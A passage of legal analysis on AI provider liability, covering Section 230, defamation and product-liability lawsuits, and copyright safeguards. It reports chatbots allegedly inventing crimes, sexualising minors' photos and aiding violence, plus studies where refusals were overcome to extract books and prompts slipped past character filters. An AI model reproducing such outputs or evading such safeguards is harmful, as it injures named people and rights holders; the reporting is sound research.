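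The lawsuits against Elon Musk's company xAI raise a harder question about shared responsibility. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that the company's chatbot, Grok, turned photographs of them into sexual images, as Miller (2026) reports in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. A user who uploads a photograph and asks for a sexual version provides the victim's face and the unlawful purpose. Grok allegedly generated the body, which is part of what makes the image abusive. Under subsection (f)(3), a court can hold both responsible "in part", whereas in a copyright case it might have to choose which of them made the copy. If it did hold both responsible, the user's greater blame would not protect xAI.

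Grok also replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, considers what happens when X spreads a fake video and Grok then assesses it. The easiest approach is to treat the video and the assessment as separate pieces of information. X can claim protection for a user's video, but it has a much weaker claim if Grok wrongly labels the video real or names an innocent person as the culprit.

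A company keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI only to sort what others have written. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the federal court in northern California held that X could use generative AI to moderate posts without losing that protection, as Crowell recounts. A decision to remove a post concerns somebody else's information, whether a person or a model makes the decision. Ordinary hosting is also still protected. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed claims against Google over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in its Play Store. A website that hosts models fine-tuned by hobbyists could make the same argument if a hobbyist had trained one to spread lies about a neighbour.

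In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok against pretrial rulings that had denied them the full protection of Section 230. The rulings came in litigation that combines thousands of lawsuits over the alleged effects of social media on young people. The companies could appeal before trial only if the statute gave them immunity from suit, a right not to face a trial at all, which American law grants mostly to government officials. The court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, so a company that loses on it early in a lawsuit has to wait for the final judgment to appeal, like any other defendant. It admitted that its earlier opinions had used the word "immunity" loosely.

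In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the decision will make small services pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and that they will remove users' speech to avoid them. This is a serious problem for websites that only host what others write, because much of the protection's value comes from early dismissal. The decision matters less for chatbots, whose providers have a weaker claim to the defence. But it may delay an authoritative answer on whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's words. If a trial judge in California decides that it does not, the company will normally have to go through the trial, or get special permission, before the appeals court can consider the question.

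The court also hinted at how it views content that a company helps to make, repeating from *Barnes* that Section 230 protects decisions about content "generated entirely by third parties" and noting that services remain liable for creating content. Neither passage was about AI, but a model provider would have trouble showing that its model's answers were generated "entirely" by third parties.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

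A German court has already decided whether an AI answer is the provider's own content. In January 2026 the Munich publisher Verlagshaus24 searched Google for its name and the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. Above the search results, Google showed an AI Overview, a summary written by its model. The summary began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. It also connected the publisher with other companies and cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google in February, then asked the court to order the company to stop.

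LG München I (2026), the regional court's judgment of 28 May, largely granted the order, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that it was only operating a search engine. Under German case law, a search engine has to act on unlawful results only after somebody tells it about an obvious violation. The judges gave several reasons for not applying that rule:

- The overview summarised the results in its own words and its own structure, with an introduction, a list of the scam's typical features and advice on what to do.
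- It contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the connection with the other companies.
- Google could check an overview against the pages it drew on, whereas it cannot find out whether a stranger's website is accurate.
- People need search results to use the internet, but they can manage without overviews.
- If Google were not responsible, the publisher would have no one to sue for the invented claims, since none of the linked websites had made them.

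Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, and added that the overviews would be of little use if everyone had to check them. This is a good answer to disclaimers in general, because a company cannot easily promote a product as a quick way to get answers and then argue that sensible people ignore those answers.

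The German judges refused to let Google use the protection for hosts in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers information that a user of the service has provided. An American judge who followed *Roommates.com* would probably also deny Google Section 230 immunity for the invented connection, because Google's model had added the false claim. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's reply that the overviews are meant to "reflect" information already on the web, but this one did not do so accurately.

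The two laws could give different results for other parts of the overview. Google submitted customer reviews and forum posts that complained about unfulfilled subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders. The Munich order covers both the invented connection and the claim that the publisher kept demanding money from people who had already paid. An American judge might have treated the two separately and applied Section 230 to any accusation that the overview had taken accurately from a customer's review. The Munich court's first reason, that the overview used its own words and structure, would also make Google responsible for an accurate summary, although the court did not have to decide a case where the whole summary was accurate.

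Google said it would appeal, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The judges did not decide whether a company must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained and Google still had not compared the text with its sources. They also did not need to find Google at fault, because German law allows courts to order a company to stop making a false statement without proof of fault. An American plaintiff who overcomes Section 230 in a case like example (b) must still prove fault to get damages.

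## When the output is the provider's own: fault, and help given to wrongdoers

Even if the output is the provider's own and a Section 230 defence fails, the claimant must still prove an ordinary legal wrong. Outside copyright, that usually means showing that the provider had relevant knowledge or failed to take reasonable care.

### An accusation that its only reader disbelieved

Mark Walters hosts American radio programmes about gun rights. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 OpenAI won summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial. *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent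 grounds for the decision.

The judge first considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the text. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* recounts that Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read OpenAI's warnings about it. He also knew that the training data for his version of ChatGPT ended before the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he worked out that the accusation was false. The judge concluded that such a reader would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" without checking it.

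Walters also could not prove fault. Because he was a public figure, he had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The judge found that he had not proved even negligence, since he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make things up. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer would be liable for its model's mistakes however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to prevent errors, and Walters did not rebut this.

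Finally, Walters admitted that the accusation had done him no damage. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The case was so weak that it settles little. As the Technology & Marketing Law Blog points out, if general warnings always defeated a claim, nobody could ever win a suit over a chatbot's false statements. The ruling makes more sense as a decision about Riehl, who had specific reasons to doubt this answer. Tedone thinks courts will find it harder to assume that users doubt chatbots as people come to rely on them at work. The finding on fault may last longer, and it favours large companies. OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge its care, and a small developer may not be able to afford to meet that standard.

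### Accusations that Google had already heard about

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, has a stronger argument on fault because he complained to Google before its AI products made the statements he is suing over. In December 2023 he told Google publicly that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him and wrote two months later that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent written notices that reached Google's legal department. He alleges that Google's AI products then produced 22 more false statements about him by mid-October, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

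In *Starbuck v. Google* (2026), Google relied heavily on Walters's defeat when it asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, but the court refused. Judge Adams noted that the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, whereas nobody had yet shown the Delaware court which warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the accusation.

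Starbuck is a public figure for the purposes of this motion, so he too must eventually prove actual malice by the particular people at Google who were responsible for the publication. That is hard to do when no employee wrote the statement, but Starbuck's notices may solve the problem. Adams thought it possible that the notices had identified these accusations and reached people who could have stopped them but did nothing. If the evidence supports this, the malice would lie in those people's decision to ignore a known falsehood.

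Other parts of Starbuck's complaint are much less convincing. He alleges that Google's AI "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having been engineered to harm people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he wanted the court to disbelieve the AI's statements about him but believe its statements about itself. Adams accepted the allegations because Delaware courts require only that success be possible at this stage, a lower standard than federal courts use. Google's logs should be far better evidence of the number of users, since a chatbot that can invent a criminal conviction can also invent that number.

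Google did not argue Section 230 in this motion, and it accepted for the time being that an AI output can be defamatory. Krista Baughman, who argued the motion for Starbuck, also wrote the Daily Journal article contending that Section 230 does not protect chatbots.

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel company in Minnesota, may have the best case against Google. It alleges that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it, and cited pages that did not report any such suit. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract because of it, and the company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the claim considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. In January 2026 a federal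 judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court.

### The invented crime, with fault added

The person in example (b), whom a chatbot falsely says went to prison for fraud, could overcome the first obstacle that Walters met. The user asked an ordinary question about somebody and had no special reason to doubt the answer. The user could see a warning at the bottom of the screen that the chatbot makes mistakes, but could not tell from it that this particular conviction never happened.

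Fault is harder to prove. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, but would still need the evidence that Walters lacked, such as expert testimony that careful developers make a chatbot find a source before it accuses a named person of a crime, and that this company did not. Showing that the model sometimes invents things would not be enough. If one company trained the model and another built the chatbot, a court would have to assess the care each took.

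The claimant must also have suffered harm. The loss is easy to identify if the user was a landlord who then refused to rent the claimant a flat, but there may be almost nothing to compensate if the user was merely curious and forgot the answer. Tedone expects the same difficulty in England, because claimants there must show serious harm to reputation and chatbots may tell different users different things.

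A complaint to the provider could change the result. Suppose the claimant writes to the provider with proof that there was no conviction, and the chatbot repeats the accusation a month later. The provider now knows about a specific falsehood, and a jury could find it careless for doing nothing. After *Cox*, a copyright owner gains much less from sending such a notice if the infringement is the user's, because knowledge does not prove intent. In defamation the provider answers for its own statement, so its knowledge bears directly on whether it was at fault.

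### Injury to the person using the chatbot

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and became increasingly withdrawn. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which employed the founders before and after they ran the company.

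In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The defendants mainly argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. The court's reasoning on these claims did not involve Section 230.

Product liability law can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products. Judge Anne Conway accepted that the app was a product where Garcia's claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia complained, among other things, that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed the characters to imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway's distinction works well for age checks but is less clear for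 the stuttering, which consists of words the model writes.

On free speech, Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, but she was "not prepared" to hold this early in the case that the output was speech. The defendants had compared it to dialogue in video games, which the Constitution protects, without explaining why the two were alike. Conway doubted that a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to a language model.

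Claimants in defamation and injury cases tend to need different answers to whether AI output is speech. Starbuck needs a court to treat the output as Google's statement, while Garcia benefited from a judge's doubt that a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a design can be dangerous even if some of its output is speech, and the law has never protected every false statement of fact. But an AI company will probably argue that a court cannot treat the same sentence as the company's own speech when imposing liability and as a mere mechanical product when the company claims constitutional protection.

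Garcia also claimed ordinary negligence. In Florida, people whose activities create a foreseeable risk to others have a duty to reduce that risk if they can control it. She alleged that the defendants knew the dangers before they released the app, and Conway found that sufficient. Claims that the company failed to warn parents and misled users into thinking the characters were real people also survived.

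No jury or appeals court tested these rulings. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The settlement was part of an agreement in principle with several families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

The case over Adam Raine's death is pending. California has combined it with other lawsuits against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at twelve, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts it at thirteen. The claimants argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Unlike the defendants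 in the Florida case, OpenAI has raised Section 230, but no judge appears to have ruled on that defence as of early December 2026.

These cases will take a long time. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen in July, and that lawyers for the claimants told the judge there could soon be 50 or more. In August the judge was still approving the lawyers who will lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, and that many of their allegations resemble earlier claims against Meta.

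### Sexual images made with Grok

The user was the person harmed in the Raine and Garcia cases, but in the suit three Tennessee teenagers brought against xAI, the user was allegedly a wrongdoer who had xAI's model, Grok, generate sexual images of them.

The teenagers may not have to prove that xAI helped somebody else commit a wrong. They can argue that xAI's own system made the images, or that a tool that will make such images from a stranger's photograph is defectively designed. The design argument is easier here than in Garcia's case because the complaint is about what the tool will do to a real person's picture, not about an idea it expressed. A free-speech defence would be weak, since the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children. xAI would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable when the request itself described the image.

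In many crimes, the model supplies only words, and the user must then act on them to cause the harm. The victim's claim against the provider then depends much more on the law about helping wrongdoers.

### What counts as helping

Aiding and abetting is the common-law counterpart of contributory infringement, and Justice Sotomayor would have applied it in *Cox*. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub, for which the terrorist group ISIS took responsibility, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute on terrorism. ISIS had used their platforms to recruit members and raise money. The Court started from a three-part test:

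1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware, when helping, of having a role in illegal or wrongful activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

Courts decide whether help was substantial by considering six factors: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Justice Thomas, writing for all nine justices, treated these factors as a way to determine whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong. More knowledge can make up for less help, and vice versa.

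The family's claim failed that test. ISIS used the platforms as anyone could, and the algorithms that recommended its posts treated them like any other content. After that, the companies mostly just failed to remove ISIS, and failing to act is not normally a form of assistance. The family also did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan this attack. Thomas did not rule out liability for a company that provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group amounts to helping with an attack.

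*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the case about gun manufacturers on which Sotomayor relied, added a requirement of purpose. Under federal criminal law, a person aids and abets a crime by taking an affirmative step to further it, intending it to succeed. Justice Kagan, again for a unanimous Court, explained that aiding and abetting normally concerns a particular crime. To be liable for aiding a whole category of crimes, a company must have participated in a more pervasive and systematic way. A manufacturer that knows some dealers break the law and fails to police them is indifferent, which is not enough to make it an accomplice.

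These rulings protect a provider from the broadest claims. Any company with hundreds of millions of users knows that some of them are planning crimes, but neither that general knowledge nor a failure to find those users makes it an accomplice.

### When a company adapts its help to one customer

In Garcia's case, Judge Conway distinguished *Taamneh* and allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies to proceed. In federal courts in Florida, such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the specialised computing that the app needed to run. Conway reasoned that Twitter's service was open to everyone, whereas only sophisticated customers could buy Google's, and Google had adapted it to Character Technologies' needs.

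The judge inferred Google's knowledge from its earlier research into the dangers of its chatbot technology. This is the weaker part of the ruling, because knowing that a type of model can mislead people is not the same as knowing that another company is selling a defective app. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* adds that the judge could not at that stage consider evidence of what Google had since done to correct the problem.

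A model provider that merely sells API access on standard terms to companies that build the model into their products resembles Twitter in *Taamneh*. If its engineers helped a customer adapt the model, knowing that the customer's app was harming children, the decision would protect the provider much less.

### The Buffalo shooting

A careless company may still escape liability if a criminal's own choice broke the link between the company's conduct and the harm. In 2022 a gunman murdered ten people in a racist attack in Buffalo, New York. Victims' families sued social media companies, arguing that addictive features had drawn him into extremist material. New York's highest court dismissed all the claims in November 2026, but Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes its seven judges as badly divided.

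The claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan failed under Section 230 because the families had not identified any addictive features of those services. For Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit, the majority held that the gunman's acts broke the chain of causation because mass murder was not a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their platforms. A footnote limits this holding to cases where the features allegedly harmed the attacker rather than the claimants directly, which leaves room for lawsuits like the Raine family's, in which the user was the victim.

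Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the deciding vote. She agreed with the dissenters that the families had adequately alleged a wrongfully addictive design. But the gunman had researched and planned the attack extensively, and she knew of no court that had held that provocative content was the legal cause of a violent crime. She also noted that the families' case depended on extremist content that the platforms made available.

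### Answering a would-be attacker

A chatbot that helps somebody plan an attack does more than the platforms in *Taamneh* and the Buffalo case did. ISIS's posts came from ISIS, but a chatbot writes a new answer for one person, taking account of what that person has said. Writing the answer is an act, not a failure to remove something. The claimant can therefore respond to the arguments that the company merely stood by and that somebody else supplied the dangerous content.

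Those differences concern the amount and kind of help, not what the company knew. A user may tell the model exactly whom they want to hurt without any employee reading the conversation. A court could fairly attribute the model's answer to the company, as the courts discussed earlier attributed software's actions to a person, but that would not mean the company had the model's "knowledge" or wanted the attack to succeed. Liability in *Taamneh* required a guilty state of mind, and an automatic reply is poor evidence of one. A company that has trained its model to refuse such requests has good evidence of the opposite purpose.

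The claim against the company is stronger if its monitoring flags an account, an employee reads the user's plan, and the company lets the model keep helping. The company then knows about a particular person and a particular crime, which Mexico could not show about the gun manufacturers, and each new answer gives that person more help. The company might still argue that it was indifferent and did not want anybody hurt, but under *Taamneh* strong knowledge and direct help can support an inference of culpable participation. An aiding-and-abetting claim against a provider is likely to succeed only on facts close to these.

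Negligence does not require the company to have known or intended anything, so it is the more promising claim for most victims. They must show that the company could have foreseen the danger and that its carelessness caused the harm. The Buffalo ruling is an obstacle, but a chatbot case can be stronger on both points that troubled Halligan. An attack is harder to call unforeseeable if the user described it to the chatbot in advance, and the content came from the company's own model. Victims would still have to show that the chatbot's help made a difference. If the user had already decided what to do and could have found the same general information in a library, the chatbot's answer may not have caused the harm.

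Several American lawsuits now raise these questions:

- A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
- Another suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had played a role. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss it in favour of related state cases, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. That was a ruling about which court should hear the claims, not about OpenAI's responsibility.
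- A third alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

The North Carolina allegation best fits the argument that a chatbot gives more than passive help, because it concerns advice adapted to one person and one victim. The Florida case may depend on how much the gunman disclosed. If he asked only general questions, OpenAI is in a similar position to a library or a search engine. If he made his intentions plain, the argument that OpenAI "could not have known" depends on whether it should have been monitoring his conversations.

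A victim who already knows who the dangerous user is can ask a court to have the user's account suspended, which is a simpler remedy than damages. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. Within days a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge did not have to decide whether OpenAI had been at fault, and the order applied to only one customer. A similar order would be ineffective against a company whose weights the man had downloaded. That company would also have a stronger defence against damages since, like a gun manufacturer, it would have no contact with the user when the harm occurred.

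## What providers have done to prevent unlawful outputs

A court order suspending one dangerous user's account does not stop other users from making the same request, so providers rely mainly on measures that apply to everyone. These measures act at different stages, from the training data to the finished output, and none of them prevents every unlawful output.

### Where a provider can intervene

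Providers can exclude a work from the training data so that the model cannot memorise it, or delete repeated copies, since models tend to memorise what they process many times. Famous works are hard to exclude completely because, for example, a film character also appears in fan art, toy advertisements and reviews. Removing a work from a finished model is also difficult and usually requires retraining. Filtering the training data does not affect text that a service fetches from the web to answer a question.

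Developers also train models to refuse by giving them examples of requests to decline. The model learns to decline similar requests in other wordings, but it does not check who owns a work. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, located a copyright refusal mechanism inside gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes. The DeepSeek model they compared it with had no equivalent. When they strengthened the mechanism, gpt-oss-20b cited copyright as a reason not to give the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce texts it would otherwise have declined to provide, but mostly made them up. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that the model could have reproduced the work. The researchers did not establish whether OpenAI had trained the mechanism deliberately.

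A provider can also screen prompts before they reach the model, using a list of forbidden names or a separate program that checks each request. A list easily blocks "draw Wonder Woman", but it also blocks the same request from a designer who works for the studio, and it misses a prompt that carefully describes her costume without naming her.

Output filters check what the model has produced. A text filter can compare an answer with a stored collection of protected works and block it if too many consecutive words match. This works well against exact copying, but it misses works outside the collection and can miss translations and close paraphrases, which may also infringe. For images, a second model checks whether the result shows a known character, whatever the prompt said.

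### Why characters are harder to block than text

A filter can check whether an answer contains a page of a novel by matching the exact words. It has to judge likeness to detect a superhero in a picture, because each new picture can show him in a different pose, from a different angle or in a different style.

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas et al., 2026) tested how well 14 openly available models could make that judgement on 14,809 pictures, some of which showed well-known characters, celebrities or company logos. The best model was right 67.7% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right about 54% of the time. Some of the errors may come from the set-up, because people had labelled each picture for one particular character or brand while the models had to look for any. A provider with reference pictures of one superhero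 could probably do better.

Prompts are also an unreliable guide to what a model will produce. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes experiments on Midjourney by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen. A request for a yellow cartoon character with goggles and overalls produced Universal's Minions, and the word "screencap" alone produced Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from *Frozen*. Neither prompt named a character, so a list of forbidden names would not have blocked them.

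Even a classifier that recognized copyrighted characters perfectly could not tell a parody from an infringement. The length of a match is a rough guide to whether copying text is lawful, but there is no similarly simple guide for characters.

### Song lyrics in Claude

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023. They soon asked for a preliminary injunction that would, among other things, have required Anthropic to keep the measures it already used to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. The parties settled that part of the request in December 2024, and Judge Eumi Lee signed their agreement on 2 January 2025.

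Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing "Guardrails" and apply them consistently to the input and output text of new models. It may change them if this does not materially reduce their effectiveness. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic must investigate and either explain how and when it will address the problem or state that it will not. The publishers can then go back to the court. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and the dispute over training on lyrics continued.

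The lawsuit turned Anthropic's guardrails into a promise that a judge can enforce, but it did not necessarily cause Anthropic to introduce them, since they were already in place and the agreement gives no date for them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024) reports that Lee had strongly recommended the agreement at a hearing. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Reaches Agreement With Music Publishers Over AI Copyright Dispute*, Anthropic described it as consistent with its own priorities. Both accounts can be true, because a company gives up little by promising to keep what it already has. The agreement's weakness is its lack of a measurable standard. Anthropic must not make the guardrails materially worse, but the agreement does not record how well they worked.

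In its standing instructions for Claude's search tool, Anthropic also tells the model not to reproduce more than a short sentence from any page it fetches. The software developer Simon Willison speculates in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the news publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI may help explain this restriction, but the music publishers' case against Anthropic would explain it equally well.

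### OpenAI's filter and the logs from before it

OpenAI introduced an output filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and news articles. Conversations from before the filter are especially valuable to the authors and news organisations suing the company because they show what users received without it. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered".

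The order is separate from Wang's November 2025 order for a sample of 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused to reconsider that earlier order in December.

If the claimants can compare conversations from before and after the filter, they will have a measurement of its effect on ordinary users that researchers outside OpenAI lack. A large drop in copying would reflect well on the filter, but it would also suggest that OpenAI could have prevented much of the earlier copying by introducing it sooner. Litigation probably influenced the filter, which focuses on books and news articles, the kinds of works at issue in the lawsuits. OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to want ChatGPT reciting other people's work.

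### How much of a book still gets out

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, researchers tested whether four commercial models would reproduce 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, measured the share of each book that a model returned in long, nearly exact passages. They counted only passages containing at least 100 matching words, so coincidence cannot explain the results. For the first Harry Potter novel, the shares were:

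| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to overcome a refusal first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released weeks after the lyrics agreement, had safeguards that blocked a direct request for the novel but not a determined effort to extract it.

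These figures are not typical, because the researchers mostly chose books they knew another model had memorised and mainly reported the run that extracted the most. Most of their attempts on books in copyright produced 10% or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. The researchers told the companies about the results in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Providers have since replaced all four models with newer ones.

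Some models refused and others did not, which bears on who makes the copy. A user who has to get around a refusal to obtain a novel clearly wants that novel, whereas Gemini and Grok supplied it without refusing.

### What Midjourney blocked

Disney and Universal allege that Midjourney could have blocked their characters but chose not to. The studios say a subscriber who asked for violence or nudity got a message that the "AI Moderator" was unsure about the prompt. Midjourney's published standards also ruled out hate speech and misleading images of public figures, but the service generated images of Darth Vader on request. The studios say they wrote to Midjourney asking it to block prompts for their characters and screen the results. Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter, and the studios say they heard nothing more before they sued in June 2025.

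The allegation is stronger for prompts that name a character, because Midjourney was already blocking some prompts automatically and could have added "Darth Vader" to the list in minutes. Its ability to detect nudity does not show that it could have recognised the Minions in a finished picture. Yelena Ambartsumian, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, thinks Midjourney does not want such controls because its users like recognisable characters. She adds that determining whether an output infringes is not simple.

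The court will have a lot of evidence about what subscribers asked for, since the judge handling discovery referred in June 2026 to tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. The judge refused to make the studios disclose prompts they had tried but left out of their complaints. Tushnet, in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, objects that this makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to get an infringing picture. The objection is fair for the studios' own examples, since failed attempts would show that a safeguard had worked. The subscribers' prompts are much better evidence of ordinary use, although a prompt associated with a character does not always produce an infringing picture.

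### How often image services draw protected characters

In March 2026 Hoag and colleagues tested 14 image models, 11 commercial services and three with downloadable weights. They used 1,809 prompts based on 201 characters, celebrities and brands. Some prompts named the subject and others only described its appearance. For each model, the researchers recorded how often the service refused and how often it returned a picture in which another AI model recognised a character, celebrity or logo.

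The three downloadable models did not refuse any prompts. All the commercial services refused some, but Stability AI's refused only about 1% and Amazon's Titan about half. All 14 models produced recognisable material for more than 10% of the prompts, and six did so for more than 40%.

Whether a prompt gave a name made a large difference. Two Amazon models and one from Runway, which sells image and video tools, refused about 80% of prompts with a name, and most of those they accepted were for logos. Across all models, an average of about 50% of prompts with a name produced recognisable material, compared with 27% or 28% of descriptions. Services refused only 7% or 8% of descriptions. This pattern would be expected if many providers rely on lists of names, though the researchers could not see which safeguard caused a refusal.

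Comic-book heroes and villains got the most refusals on average, and were the only category in which Google's Imagen 3 and 4 refused more than 5% of prompts. A studio with a famous superhero therefore seems to get more protection than the owner of a video game character, even though copyright law makes no such distinction.

The model that checked the study's pictures had been right 67.7% of the time, and models of its family tended to find characters that were not there, which would inflate the results. Errors in the descriptions, one of which gave Wonder Woman golden hair, could have the opposite effect. A picture of a recognisable character is also not always infringing. The researchers work for companies in the Sony group, which has an interest in the subject because it owns film and music rights, but they published their method and warn against reading the results as a legal assessment.

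### Sora and Grok

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model and app for making short videos, on 30 September 2025. Rights holders who did not want their characters used had to opt out, and users quickly filled the app with famous cartoon figures. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would get more detailed control, closer to an opt-in system. He also said that OpenAI wanted to share revenue with those who allowed the use of their characters.

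On 11 December Disney announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes a three-year licence covering characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*, for use in both Sora and ChatGPT's image tool. Under such a licence, a service's safeguards should let users generate Darth Vader but must still block characters from studios that have not agreed.

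The Sora change came too quickly for a lawsuit to have forced it, though OpenAI knew that Disney and Universal had already sued Midjourney. The change also helped OpenAI commercially, since a studio has little reason to license characters that users can already generate for free.

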